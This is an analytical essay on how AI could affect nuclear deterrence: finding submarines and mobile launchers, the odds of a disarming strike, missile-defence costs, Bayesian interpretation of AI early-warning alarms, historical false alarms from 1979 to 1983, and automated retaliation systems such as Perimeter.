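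One of Stefanick's reasons is that better software can ease but not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed submarines. When a sensor searches a large, noisy area, software has to classify its readings as submarine or noise thousands or even millions of times an hour. At a million readings an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms an hour. To reduce these, operators have to make the software less sensitive, which causes it to miss submarines with faint signals. The search is also uncertain because a submarine can move into water that has already been searched. Under the standard formula for a random search, searching for the time needed to sweep an area once gives a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. Searching for three times as long raises the chance to 95 per cent, but it never reaches 100 per cent.

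Magnetic, laser and radar sensors also have limits. A submarine's magnetic disturbance shrinks with the cube of distance, so a detector must be a thousand times more sensitive to work at ten times the range. Pimpale reports that China developed a detector in 2017 that could find a submarine 6 kilometres away, which means it could cover about 113 square kilometres. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and watching 20 million square kilometres at once would take about 177,000 drones, each carrying one of these detectors. Laser satellites can find submarines within about 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Radar satellites can detect submarine wakes in some conditions, though Stefanick knows of no evidence that they can reliably track a submarine moving slowly at great depth.

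Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that only one technology in this debate, AI processing of passive sonar, could improve detection. He calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pimpale agrees that no single technology would be decisive but expects a combination to work, because most of the missing pieces are software that a country with better AI could improve quickly. He thinks such a country could build the whole surveillance system in two to four years.

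Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to search for than American ones because they mostly stay in "bastions", defended waters near their own coasts. Watching a bastion of 500,000 square kilometres would take only about 4,400 of the drones described above, but Russian or Chinese ships, aircraft and mines could attack them. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help the side protecting its submarines more than the side hunting them, since a country can install and maintain sensors much more easily near home than across a distant ocean. For example, if AI helped Russia detect American attack submarines in the Barents Sea, that would protect the Russian missile submarines there.

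Stefanick assumes this technology will improve in parallel on both sides, while Pimpale's argument depends on one side getting far ahead. Even then, the leader would have to put sensors in waters its rival controls or search an enormous open ocean. China is investing in underwater drones and an initiative called Transparent Oceans, but Horowitz (2026) cautioned in testimony to a US congressional commission that public information about both is limited.

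### Finding mobile launchers

Missile-carrying trucks are easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and even commercial ones can now image moving trucks. According to Pimpale, these satellites pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of a system for continuous coverage in 2028. AI would sort the images, which already arrive faster than analysts can study them. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are many pictures for training the software.

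The longer an attacker takes to strike a mobile launcher after spotting it, the larger the area the attacker must cover. Half an hour after a satellite spots it, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After three minutes, the area is only 28 square kilometres. Cutting the delay by a factor of ten cuts the area by a factor of a hundred, so the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it. The delay includes the warhead's flight time, unless the attacker can redirect the warhead in flight.

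Technological change has favoured states trying to find and destroy mobile missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's launchers persistently, although he did not think they were sure to survive a nuclear attack. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, describes a growing American ability to attack other states' mobile nuclear forces.

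Countries have cheap ways to hide mobile missiles. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, studies the competition between survivable arsenals and the weapons that threaten them, and both Pimpale and Lalwani draw on his later work on mobile missiles. Drivers can shelter whenever a satellite is due, though this stops working once coverage is continuous. They can also use mountains, which block radar from some angles. Metal netting over a road blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and cloth on top blocks cameras. Jammers can drown out a satellite's radar, and decoys multiply the targets. If a country had 100 launchers and 900 convincing decoys, an attacker with enough warheads for 500 vehicles would destroy only about half of the real launchers.

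AI could also help states hide their nuclear forces, for instance by planning the movements of decoys to mimic real launchers. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) likewise concludes that the technologies that could expose submarines and launchers might also protect them, through deception and more robust communication, navigation and warning of attack.

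Pimpale expects the state hunting the launchers to counter each of these measures. Laser satellites might detect a launcher's exhaust seeping through the netting, which would push the owner to use sealed tunnels or electric trucks. This would resemble the costly shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned. But he concedes that many launchers would survive in such a network, so the owner could still retaliate after a first strike, but keeping that ability would cost more.

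Finding nuclear forces is much easier in peacetime, because Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons at known locations. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea.

### Hitting everything at once

A disarming strike would be enormous. A 2006 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, cited by Pimpale, counted 799 targets the United States would have to hit in Russia and estimated that this would take 2,890 warheads. The attack would also have to be fast. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which might give the country under attack time to launch on warning. A missile fired from a submarine on a flattened path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

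These missiles do not depend on AI. Pimpale mainly doubts whether an attacker could coordinate the strike, because it would take months of preparation across several military branches, and a leak could lead the victim to disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea.

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one target can still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose it has to destroy 100 launchers and 10 submarines and has a 99 per cent chance against each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99 to the power of 110, or about 33 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each.

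Real failures would probably be correlated. Correlation within groups of targets makes a perfect strike more likely but a failed one much worse. If the 110 targets fell into ten groups of 11, and every target in a group survived or was destroyed together, the chance of a perfect strike would rise to about 90 per cent, but a failure would leave at least 11 weapons. If all 110 survived or were destroyed together, the attacker would have a 99 per cent chance of complete success and a 1 per cent chance of destroying nothing. The average number of survivors is 1.1 in each case.

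AI adds another kind of correlated failure, because the 99 per cent is an estimate and could be wrong for every target at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the victim has a trick the software cannot recognise, and that the trick would cut the chance of destroying each target to 50 per cent. The overall chance of a perfect strike drops to about 30 per cent, and if the trick exists, about 55 weapons survive. Even if the sensors worked perfectly against a victim without the trick, the chance of a perfect strike would be no higher than about 90 per cent. An attacker that relied on the same AI model to find every target would be especially vulnerable to this kind of error.

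### Missile defence and the cost-exchange ratio

An attacker with good missile defences could escape retaliation even if it failed to destroy every target. If it had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, a defence that could stop the missiles of any two survivors would raise its chance of escaping retaliation from 33 to 90 per cent. That chance would be 83 per cent if the defence could stop the missiles of two launchers but not those of a submarine, which can carry as many as 200 warheads.

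Present defences fall far short of that. Pimpale puts the American system at 44 ground-based interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to about 96 per cent, but would use up all 44 interceptors on 11 warheads. The 96 per cent figure holds only if interceptors fail independently, which they would not if the same decoy fooled all four.

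Decoys are hard to tell from warheads in space because there is no air to slow the lighter objects, so both follow the same path. AI might distinguish them by comparing their radar and heat signatures. Pimpale also suggests laser pulses, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but barely move a heavy warhead. But Winter-Levy points out that the software would have to learn from data about enemy decoys. Rivals can hide that data or corrupt it by staging misleading missile tests. Citing Laura Grego's work on this competition, he expects the side firing the missiles to keep a large advantage. That side could also bypass missile defences with an underwater drone, such as Russia's Poseidon, or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

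Cost has also favoured the missile. The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an additional weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building interceptors would run out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI, the ratio would reverse.

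Part of Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on overheads such as legal and finance work. The other 31 to 51 per cent goes mostly on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to drop by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks this is possible because suppliers' prices also include a lot of engineering. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But he says mass production depends on know-how that few people have written down, which AI may be slow to learn.

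Pimpale's favoured defence includes 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which he estimates would cost about $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. He assumes that launches will cost $100 a kilogram, compared with about $1,600 now, and that each interceptor will cost $100,000, roughly a tenth of the cost of a similar 1980s design in today's money. At current launch prices and the 1980s production cost, the total would be $250 billion to $310 billion. Winter-Levy mentions a cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

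Even at Pimpale's prices, interceptors in orbit would cost far more than the missiles they stop, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. He supposes that it takes 10,000 interceptors to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place. Each missile that a rival adds to such a salvo therefore requires another 10,000 interceptors, which cost $2 billion at $200,000 apiece including launch. To exploit this, the rival would have to keep its missiles close together, where they are easier to destroy. But a submarine, which is the most likely to survive an attack, already carries 10 to 20.

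His case for ground-based interceptors is stronger, because they do not have to be overhead at the right moment. He expects each one to fall in price from $70 million to about $3 million and to carry many small kill vehicles that home in on separate warheads. The silo for a single interceptor costs another $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper, so he would house the interceptors in groups. Decoys cost even less than these interceptors, so the savings would still be wasted if the kill vehicles chased them.

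### Blocking the order to retaliate

The attacker could also try to stop surviving weapons from receiving orders, and even a temporary disruption could help. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, notes that an attack on the leadership might prevent decisions for minutes or hours, giving the attacker more time to find and destroy the remaining weapons.

AI is already good at finding software flaws, which is one part of this work. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example and thinks an attacker could use such flaws to confuse or delay a victim's warning systems, though he doubts that anyone could take them over outright. Many nuclear networks aren't connected to the internet, but the Stuxnet virus showed that malicious software can still reach isolated networks. An attacker could also jam radio links or destroy communications satellites, which Pimpale expects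 could delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers. Silos are harder to cut off because a country can connect them with many buried cables.

Defenders can also use AI, to find and repair flaws before an enemy finds them. Their command systems have a lot of redundancy too. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American NC3 system, and says that some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI does not help much against a bunker whose location is already known and which could survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy adds that an intruder would probably have to stay inside a network for a long time, and the victim might discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of an attack. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network, and would have to test its software on a model built from limited knowledge of a very secret system.

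Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister that may order a launch, and the commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has its Perimeter system, which was designed to transmit launch orders if a strike destroyed the leadership. Delaying retaliation helps an attacker only if it can find the remaining submarines and launchers before the delay ends.

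### Whether the victim could adapt in time

The attacker needs its new systems to be ready before the victim has countered them. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI could be ready to strike in two to five years. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, even with very advanced AI designing it, so a victim could not replace its fleet in time. But it could put up netting and build decoys within months, without advanced AI.

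The plan would also be hard to keep secret. It works best against a victim that suspects nothing and leaves its launchers in their garrisons. But the attacker also needs missile defences to intercept any surviving missiles, and nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale acknowledges both points. He considers disguised sensors, such as radar added to internet satellites, and says missile defence suits a public build-up better than a secret one. A victim that watched the interceptors go up would have years to disperse its launchers, build more missiles and put more submarines to sea.

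Pimpale replies that the country with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. This is plausible for software, since AI models can already often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The design work may therefore go faster than he assumes, but building and launching satellites will still take time.

A sudden leap in AI could nevertheless open what Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability. He is most concerned about a case in which the United States, without any new hardware, becomes much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects. Its rivals might not know that anything had changed and so would have no reason to adapt. Better analysis would make launchers easier to find, but it would not stop missiles fired from any that survived.

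### Whether a leader would trust the result

Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might well doubt it, and no test could settle the matter. Acting on the claim would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) add in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a disarming strike needs locations in real time, so locations that were correct an hour ago may be useless.

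Leaders have held back from attacking even with a large advantage. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political constraints, including a belief that the American public would not tolerate such an attack.

Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could weaken these constraints. A 5-kiloton warhead can destroy a hardened silo if the missile usually lands within 50 metres of its target. If it usually lands within 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough, and he estimates that an attack with such small weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But a 0.3-kiloton warhead works only if the attacker knows almost exactly where the target is. An attacker would know this for silos but usually not for moving trucks, so attacking trucks would require larger weapons and kill more people.

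A leader might also settle for less than a perfect strike. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal would be pointless, since the other 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American governments have long believed in damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could make leaders more willing to strike first long before it could help them destroy an adversary's entire arsenal. Winter-Levy considers this a political question that technical analysis cannot answer, because how much damage is unacceptable depends on the leader and the stakes.

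### What fear of a disarming strike could do

Pimpale expects that if major powers merely believe AI may weaken their deterrents, they will have reasons to enlarge their arsenals, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching on warning. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible, but they also expect an arms race. They are confident that deterrence will survive largely because they expect threatened states to build more warheads and decoys and disperse their launchers. These measures cost money and add to mutual distrust.

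Some protective measures also make accidents more likely. Launchers that drive faster, for example, are harder to hit but crash more often. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most worried about preserving their second-strike capability will also be the most willing to accept risky automation in their nuclear forces.

States can react strongly to a rival's sensor even when it was deployed for another purpose. When the United States deployed its THAAD missile defences in South Korea to guard against North Korean attacks, China protested that the system's radar might help to distinguish real Chinese warheads from decoys. China could at least see that THAAD had arrived, but it could not see new software that enabled the United States to find Chinese launchers in images it already had. The United States would also find it very hard to prove that it had no such software.

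## What an AI warning of attack should make a leader believe

A government that fears a disarming strike wants to know as soon as one begins, but its sensors provide only indirect evidence. Satellites detect heat, and radars detect objects in flight. People or software then have to infer whether the heat came from missiles, and whether the missiles are part of an attack or a test.

Warning systems can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, and, as Schelling noted, reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other. US senators Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They found that in 1979 American officers held 1,544 conferences about routine events and 78 about detections of possible threats to North America.

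*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimists' case that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by extracting more information from the same sensor readings. Someone would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the alarm sounds.

### How far an alarm should change a leader's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once the alarm has sounded. It needs the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f, and the prior p, which is how likely an attack seemed beforehand:

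P(attack, given an alarm) = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A leader who hears the alarm should therefore believe there is about a 1 per cent chance that it is real.

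In a severe crisis, the prior chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 100. Ten thousand such days would include 99 alarms for real attacks and only about 10 false ones, so an alarm from the same machine would now imply a 91 per cent chance of attack. The difference from calm times comes entirely from what the leader already believed about the enemy's intentions. Even if engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, an alarm would imply a 9 per cent chance of attack in calm times and 99 per cent in the crisis.

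American procedures once formally counted intelligence about an adversary's intentions as evidence of an attack. The *Appendix and Supplement* to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that assesses warnings. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

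Bayes' rule supports taking intentions into account, but an equal vote is a crude way to do it. A crisis can last for weeks without an attack, as the Cuban missile crisis did, so tension is weak evidence that missiles are in the air at a particular moment. The 91 per cent figure also depends on the machine working as well in a crisis as in calm times. If unusual troop movements and jamming raised the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, an alarm would imply only a 50 per cent chance of attack.

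### Three false alarms

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, displays at four American command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack. In an account reprinted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling the president when the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

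In November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the fault and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. The display was convincing because it showed what an all-out attack should look like. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that officers were sceptical from the start because tensions with Moscow were low, and that radar stations then confirmed they could see nothing. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month, and officers would have had less reason to doubt the same warning then.

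In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused false warnings of a missile attack on the United States. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2.25 a.m. on 3 June and 200 of them 18 seconds later. By 2.27 SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported at 2.28 that no sensor had detected anything, but the displays kept changing. One at the Pentagon showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

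Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigation that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. A Pentagon duty officer still called a higher-level conference at 2.49, which led an airborne command post to take off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

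Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war. But the GAO, the congressional watchdog, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are defensible, because starting bombers' engines is easy to reverse, but officers did it in response to a display that their own sensors contradicted.

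On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that checked these warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) argues that a satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The Soviet designers had chosen a viewing angle that should have kept sunlight out, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards its sensor.

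Petrov judged that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, although missiles would not yet have been in the radars' view. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Forden and colleagues say the General Staff may have received the warnings automatically. His superiors might well have also concluded that the alarm was false, so popular accounts may overstate his role when they credit him with saving the world.

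His was sound Bayesian reasoning, because he asked how likely a real attack was to produce this particular alarm. If only 1 per cent of real attacks began with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms showed so few, that detail would cut the chance of attack in the crisis example above from 91 to 17 per cent. But the same reasoning would not have helped in 1979, when the display showed a massive attack, and it could have misled Petrov if the United States had fired a few missiles at the Soviet leadership first.

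An AI system could remove some of the clues that led people to doubt these alarms. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks what would have happened if the officers had seen an assessment written by sophisticated software instead of a row of numbers that obviously made no sense. Software designed to combine conflicting inputs into one clear picture might have hidden the conflict, and a call to NORAD would not have resolved it if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. Experiments on automation bias offer evidence about whether officers would have challenged that conclusion.

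### What better sensors and software can and cannot fix

The United States is building a network of at least 300 to 500 low-orbit satellites to detect and track missiles, according to GAO (2026). Software could compare all their readings in a few minutes, which people could not do. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with the heat from earlier launches, and recognise the odd readings of a faulty sensor. A program that compared what each command post was receiving might have identified the 1980 fault within seconds.

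Cross-checking helps a great deal when sensors fail independently. In calm times, an alarm from a second sensor as good as the one in the example raises the chance of attack from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. In a crisis, if the first sensor sounds the alarm but the second detects nothing, the chance falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent. Officers made the same inference in 1979 and 1980 when they learned that the radars and satellites had detected nothing.

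Much of this benefit disappears if the sensors can fail for the same reason. If one false alarm in ten had a cause that fooled both sensors, two alarms in calm times would imply a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 91 per cent. Using one AI model to interpret every sensor creates this risk, however many sensors there are, and so does training separate models on the same simulated attacks.

Some remedies for the earlier false alarms repaired the faulty channel. NORAD, for instance, removed the count of missiles from its test message. Other remedies added independent checks and backups. After June 1980, SAC's duty officers had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different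 orbit to watch American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both views at once. Designers of an AI warning system could likewise include a display of raw readings that have not passed through the model.

Reliability is much harder to establish for a crisis than for ordinary days. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) points out that little data from nuclear crises exists and that peacetime data may look very different. The main example, the Cuban missile crisis, kept US forces on heightened alert for 30 days. A system that got through 30 such days without a false alarm could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, have a false-alarm rate of almost 10 per cent a day. At that rate, an alarm in the crisis example would imply a 9 per cent chance of attack, not 91 per cent. Simulations can supply more examples, but they include only the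 conditions their designers thought of, and could miss conditions like the clouds over Montana, which nobody seems to have anticipated.

A confidence score on a screen can be even more misleading. A score is calibrated if events to which the system gives 90 per cent happen nine times out of ten, and nobody can check this for nuclear attacks, because there have been none to count. The score also includes a hidden assumption about how likely an attack was before the alarm. If half of the training examples were simulated attacks, that assumption would in effect be 50 per cent. The screen would then show 99.9 per cent for the alarm in the example, when the correct figure in calm times is 1 per cent. If the developers instead adjusted the score for political tension, a leader who added his own fears about the crisis would count the same evidence twice.

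Software can also make the prior explicit. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses Pearl Harbor as its example, proposes a program in which analysts enter their beliefs about a threat and update them as intelligence arrives. It concedes that leaders may distrust the result as a black box, but argues that they might feel the same about traditional warnings. Such a program would let a president see how the answer would change if the prior were ten times lower, but it would not show which prior was right. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that when evidence is this thin, the probabilities are "fuzzy".

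Deliberate deception is harder to allow for, because the deceiver chooses when it happens. An attacker would usually want to hide its attack rather than fake one. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* suggests that an attacker might persuade officers that a nuclear explosion was a meteorite, or cause false alarms in advance so that they would hesitate over the real one. In a 1980 memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alert*, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. A third party, such as a terrorist group, might have more reason to fake an attack. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, lists an AI-fabricated nuclear threat among the dangers and recommends keeping early-warning systems physically separate from launch commands.

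### Where the saved minutes go

Messmer argues for AI in early warning mainly because it could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Time matters because most alarms have an innocent explanation that somebody will find if given long enough. Barrett and colleagues modelled this for the United States and Russia. If a false alarm takes y minutes on average to resolve and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y). Their central estimate for y was 3.5 minutes, so with five minutes to decide, 24 per cent of false alarms would remain unresolved.

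If AI halved the time needed to resolve an alarm, that share would fall to 6 per cent. But if the government also halved the time allowed for the decision, the share would return to 24 per cent. The faster warning helps only if the procedure keeps the saved minutes for checking and deliberation.

The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that earlier warning would give leaders more time to deliberate. In the 1960s, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles. Satellites extended this to between 25 and 30 minutes. By the late 1970s, American war plans included an established option to launch while under attack, which Blair thought weakened safeguards. The longer warning made that option more practical, so at least some of the extra time was probably used to make a quick launch possible. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation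 Risk* warns that AI in conventional forces may shorten the time for decisions.

AI could help more if governments used it to wait for better evidence. Barrett and colleagues distinguish launch on warning, which requires signs of attack from either satellites or radars, from launch under attack, which requires both. Other writers often call both launch on warning. For an American president facing land-based missiles, Barrett and colleagues put the typical decision time at about 20 minutes under the looser rule and 15 under the stricter one. They assume that both countries use the stricter rule in calm times and the looser one in a crisis. Switching to the looser rule would gain five minutes but give up the cross-check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Leaders would lose that check when they already thought an attack likely and a single alarm would be most persuasive.

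Faster processing could recover some of those five minutes and make the stricter rule easier to keep, but a missile would still take just as long to rise into a radar's view. It also wouldn't help much against missiles from a nearby submarine, which Barrett and colleagues estimated would leave between zero and about three minutes for a decision. They estimated that the yearly risk of a launch in response to a false alarm would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. These median estimates are very uncertain (the 90 per cent range for the higher figure is 0.02 to 7 per cent), but they suggest that where submarines patrol may matter as much as processing speed.

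### Which error a state fears more

Launching on warning only saves the launching state's own missiles from destruction on the ground; it does not stop the incoming ones. If B is the value of saving those missiles, C is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and q is the probability of attack after the alarm, then launching makes sense only when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × C, so q must exceed C/(B + C).

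For a state with secure submarines, B is small. Wright calculated in 2015 that if Russia destroyed all 450 American silo-based missiles, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. If C is 99 times B, the leader should be more than 99 per cent sure of an attack before launching, and even the crisis alarm in the example doesn't justify that much confidence. Such a state should worry most about false alarms and use AI to rule them out.

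A state whose weapons are nearly all in silos or garrisons might lose its whole deterrent by waiting. If its leaders valued B as highly as C, they would need to be only 50 per cent sure of an attack to launch, and the crisis alarm would be more than enough. They would also want a more sensitive system. Suppose they adjusted it to detect 99.9 per cent of attacks, but it then gave false alarms on 1 per cent of days, ten times as often as before. Each alarm in a crisis would then imply about a 50 per cent chance of attack, which is right at their threshold for launching.

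Fear of AI-assisted disarming strikes could push more states to plan to launch on warning, and *Against racing to AGI* adds that they would then have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. An accurate warning system would reassure these governments only if they could safely wait for confirmation. Wright wants the United States to remove the option of launching on warning from its war plans. The United States could do so because its submarines would survive an attack, but a state that relies on silos would first have to find somewhere safer to put its missiles.

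## Whether automated nuclear threats are more credible

A state that fears a surprise attack on its missiles and leaders could build a machine that would retaliate even if nobody survived to give the order. The state would then not have to launch on warning, and some strategists think its threats would also be easier to believe.

A nuclear threat against a rival with a second-strike capability is hard to believe. Carrying it out would be irrational because it would bring nuclear retaliation, so the rival may dismiss the threat as a bluff.

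Threats to defend one's own country are easier to believe than threats to defend another. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling noted that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night calculating whether that was the right policy. In an extract in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), Schelling recalls hearing Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would ever hit Russia in defence of France.

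### Ways to make a costly threat believable

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will lose if he backs out, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

Strategists call the first technique tying one's hands. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees him do it and can still swerve.

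Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" (a chapter title in *The Strategy of Conflict*) works by creating a risk of war, so nobody has to choose war. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and the disputed territory is worth 20 to the state making the threat and 10 to its target. Nobody would believe a threat to go to war for certain over a prize of 20. But the threatener might rationally take a step that created a 15 per cent risk of war, such as putting forces on alert, because its expected loss is only 15. The target faces the same expected loss to keep something worth 10, so it gives way. This is brinkmanship, a word the American politician Adlai Stevenson used in 1956 to attack Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (Arms Control Wonk, 2017).

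Appearing irrational can also be a rational strategy, since a rival may yield to a leader who seems mad enough to carry out his threat. But such a leader also seems more likely to attack without provocation, which gives the rival a reason to strike first.

Automation could make a threat more credible in two of these ways. A reliable machine would tie its owner's hands, because it would not account for the consequences of launching unless someone had programmed it to. An unreliable machine would leave a launch partly to chance.

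These techniques can serve deterrence or compellence, but the requirements differ. The lecture *Credible Commitments* explains that a state can deter passively by setting up a tripwire and leaving the next move to its opponent, with no time limit. A sensor that registers nuclear explosions could be part of such a tripwire. A compellent threat needs a deadline, so an automated one would be a countdown. The program would also have to detect compliance, for instance by determining whether an army had really withdrawn.

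### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating nuclear retaliation. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it.

In a crisis, the General Staff would send an activation message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that kept lower ranks from launching missiles on their own. Devices at the station could then detect a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions in the area. If both occurred, the equipment would form a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fire automatically and fly over the missile fields for 30 minutes, broadcasting signals that launched the nuclear missiles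 without any action by local crews.

The Soviet military tested the sequence on 13 November 1984. A command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka.

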